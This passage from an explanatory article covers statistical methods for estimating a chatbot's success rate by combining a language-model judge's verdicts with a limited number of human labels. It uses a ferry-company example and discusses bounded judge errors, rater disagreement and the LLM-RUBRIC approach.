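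The theorem may not apply to the ferry company, because a large judge may well be more accurate than a small student. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the student, the limit on what a label can be worth rises from two to eight. The actual value can be lower than the limit. In the earlier example, the judge agrees with people on 82% of system A's replies, far more often than A succeeds, yet a label is worth only 1.6.

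A judge that is right about 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones would help more, but less and less as the student improved:

| Student's true success rate | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 541 |
| 90% | 328 |
| 95% | 268 |

When only 5 replies in 100 are bad, the same judge catches 4 or 5 of them but wrongly rejects 9 or 10 good ones, so most of the replies it rejects are good. A company that planned its human judgements around the first version of its student model would find later versions harder to measure, and the differences between versions would probably be smaller too.

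There are legitimate ways around the limit. The company can give the judge the timetable and the rule on dogs, which can make it more accurate at judging than the student is at answering. The developer can also have people mark more of the kinds of replies that the judge is least certain about. Dorner and colleagues tested part of this idea by treating each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, and found that a human label used with the judge was still rarely worth more than two labels used without it.

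### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

Another way around the theorem is to accept an estimate that is slightly wrong on average in return for less random error, as Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method assumes that each of the judge's error rates lies within certain bounds. It then picks the combination of success rate and error rates within those bounds that best fits all the human and model verdicts.

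Bounds on q₁ and q₀ alone leave a wide range of possible success rates. Suppose the ferry company believes that q₁ is between 0.85 and 0.95 and q₀ between 0.6 and 0.8. System A's score of 66% is then consistent with any true success rate from 47% to 71%, and student B's 70% with any from 55% to 77%. The ranges overlap, so the company can't tell which bot is better. The range for B also excludes its true rate of 50%, because the judge's specificity for B is 0.5, below the assumed minimum of 0.6. Bounds borrowed from experience with unrelated chatbots could easily be wrong in the same way.

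Shen and colleagues therefore calculate the bounds from the human labels for the system under test, so the bounds tighten as labels are added. The method still needs human labels but is designed to get more out of each one. It reduced the mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and random error, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all replies alike. A version that treats replies differently according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If all the error were random, a 30% reduction would be equivalent to having about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest, which suits a small company, but typical gains were smaller than these figures.

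### When raters disagree for good reasons

All of this assumes that a reply is either good or bad. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicit, treating human verdicts as the truth and assuming that raters either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

The rule for combining people's ratings can change the results a lot. Suppose three passengers rate each of 100 replies. All three accept 40 of the replies, two accept another 30, one accepts another 10, and nobody accepts the last 20. The success rate is 70% if the majority decides, 40% if a reply has to satisfy everyone, and 63% if it means the average share of passengers who accept a reply. The judge's error rates also change. A judge that accepts exactly the 70 majority-approved replies makes no mistakes under the first rule, but its specificity is only 50% under the second. The choice of rule depends on what the company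 wants to know, so no statistical method can settle it.

Prediction-powered inference works well for the third definition, the average share of satisfied passengers, if the raters are a random sample of passengers. The raters don't need to agree, but the judge saves less labelling when they don't. If half the bot's replies please 70% of passengers and the other half please 30%, even a judge that always identifies which half a reply belongs to can't predict one passenger's verdict well. Its ρ² is 0.16, so 200 human labels combined with its scores give only as precise an estimate as 238 human labels alone.

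Disagreement is most serious when groups of users want different things. Suppose 70% of commuters but only 40% of tourists are happy with the student's brief replies, while 55% of each group are happy with the current bot. If the raters are all commuters, the student wins by 15 points. If half the real passengers are tourists, the two bots are level, and if three quarters are, the student loses by 7.5 points. Calibrating the judge on the commuters' labels would bring it closer to the commuters' opinion without making it reflect the tourists' opinion any better.

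In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) try to predict each rater's verdict instead of a single correct one. They point out that raters may differ in what they like, how they weigh one quality against another, and how they turn an opinion into a number, so one person may give 3 out of 4 where another with the same opinion gives 4.

The researchers used conversations in which people or simulated users sought help with Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The language model GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation. Eight were about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of sources, and the ninth was about how satisfied the user would be overall. The researchers kept the probability the model gave each possible answer, not just its top choice. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these probabilities how a particular rater would answer.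 The network has a part shared by all raters and a part specific to each one.

The training data was a modest 250 model-written conversations. Three annotators from a pool of 24 professionals marked each conversation, and 741 sets of ratings remained after quality checks. The average annotator marked about 31 conversations. For the final test, annotators talked to the chatbots and rated their own conversations.

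The network predicted overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, with a typical error of less than half a point, about half that of the language model alone. The eight detailed questions were essential. Adjusting only the model's answer to the overall question improved the predictions but left them poor.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would probably need less correction, but raters would still differ from one another. The main difficulty for a company is that the method predicts ratings only for people who have already rated some conversations, and most passengers never will. The company could recruit a panel that includes both commuters and tourists, predict every member's rating of each new conversation, and weight the predictions by how many passengers of each kind it carries. It would still need new ratings from the panel for each new bot, because a network trained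 on earlier bots' conversations may not correct for the new bot's faults that the judge overlooks.
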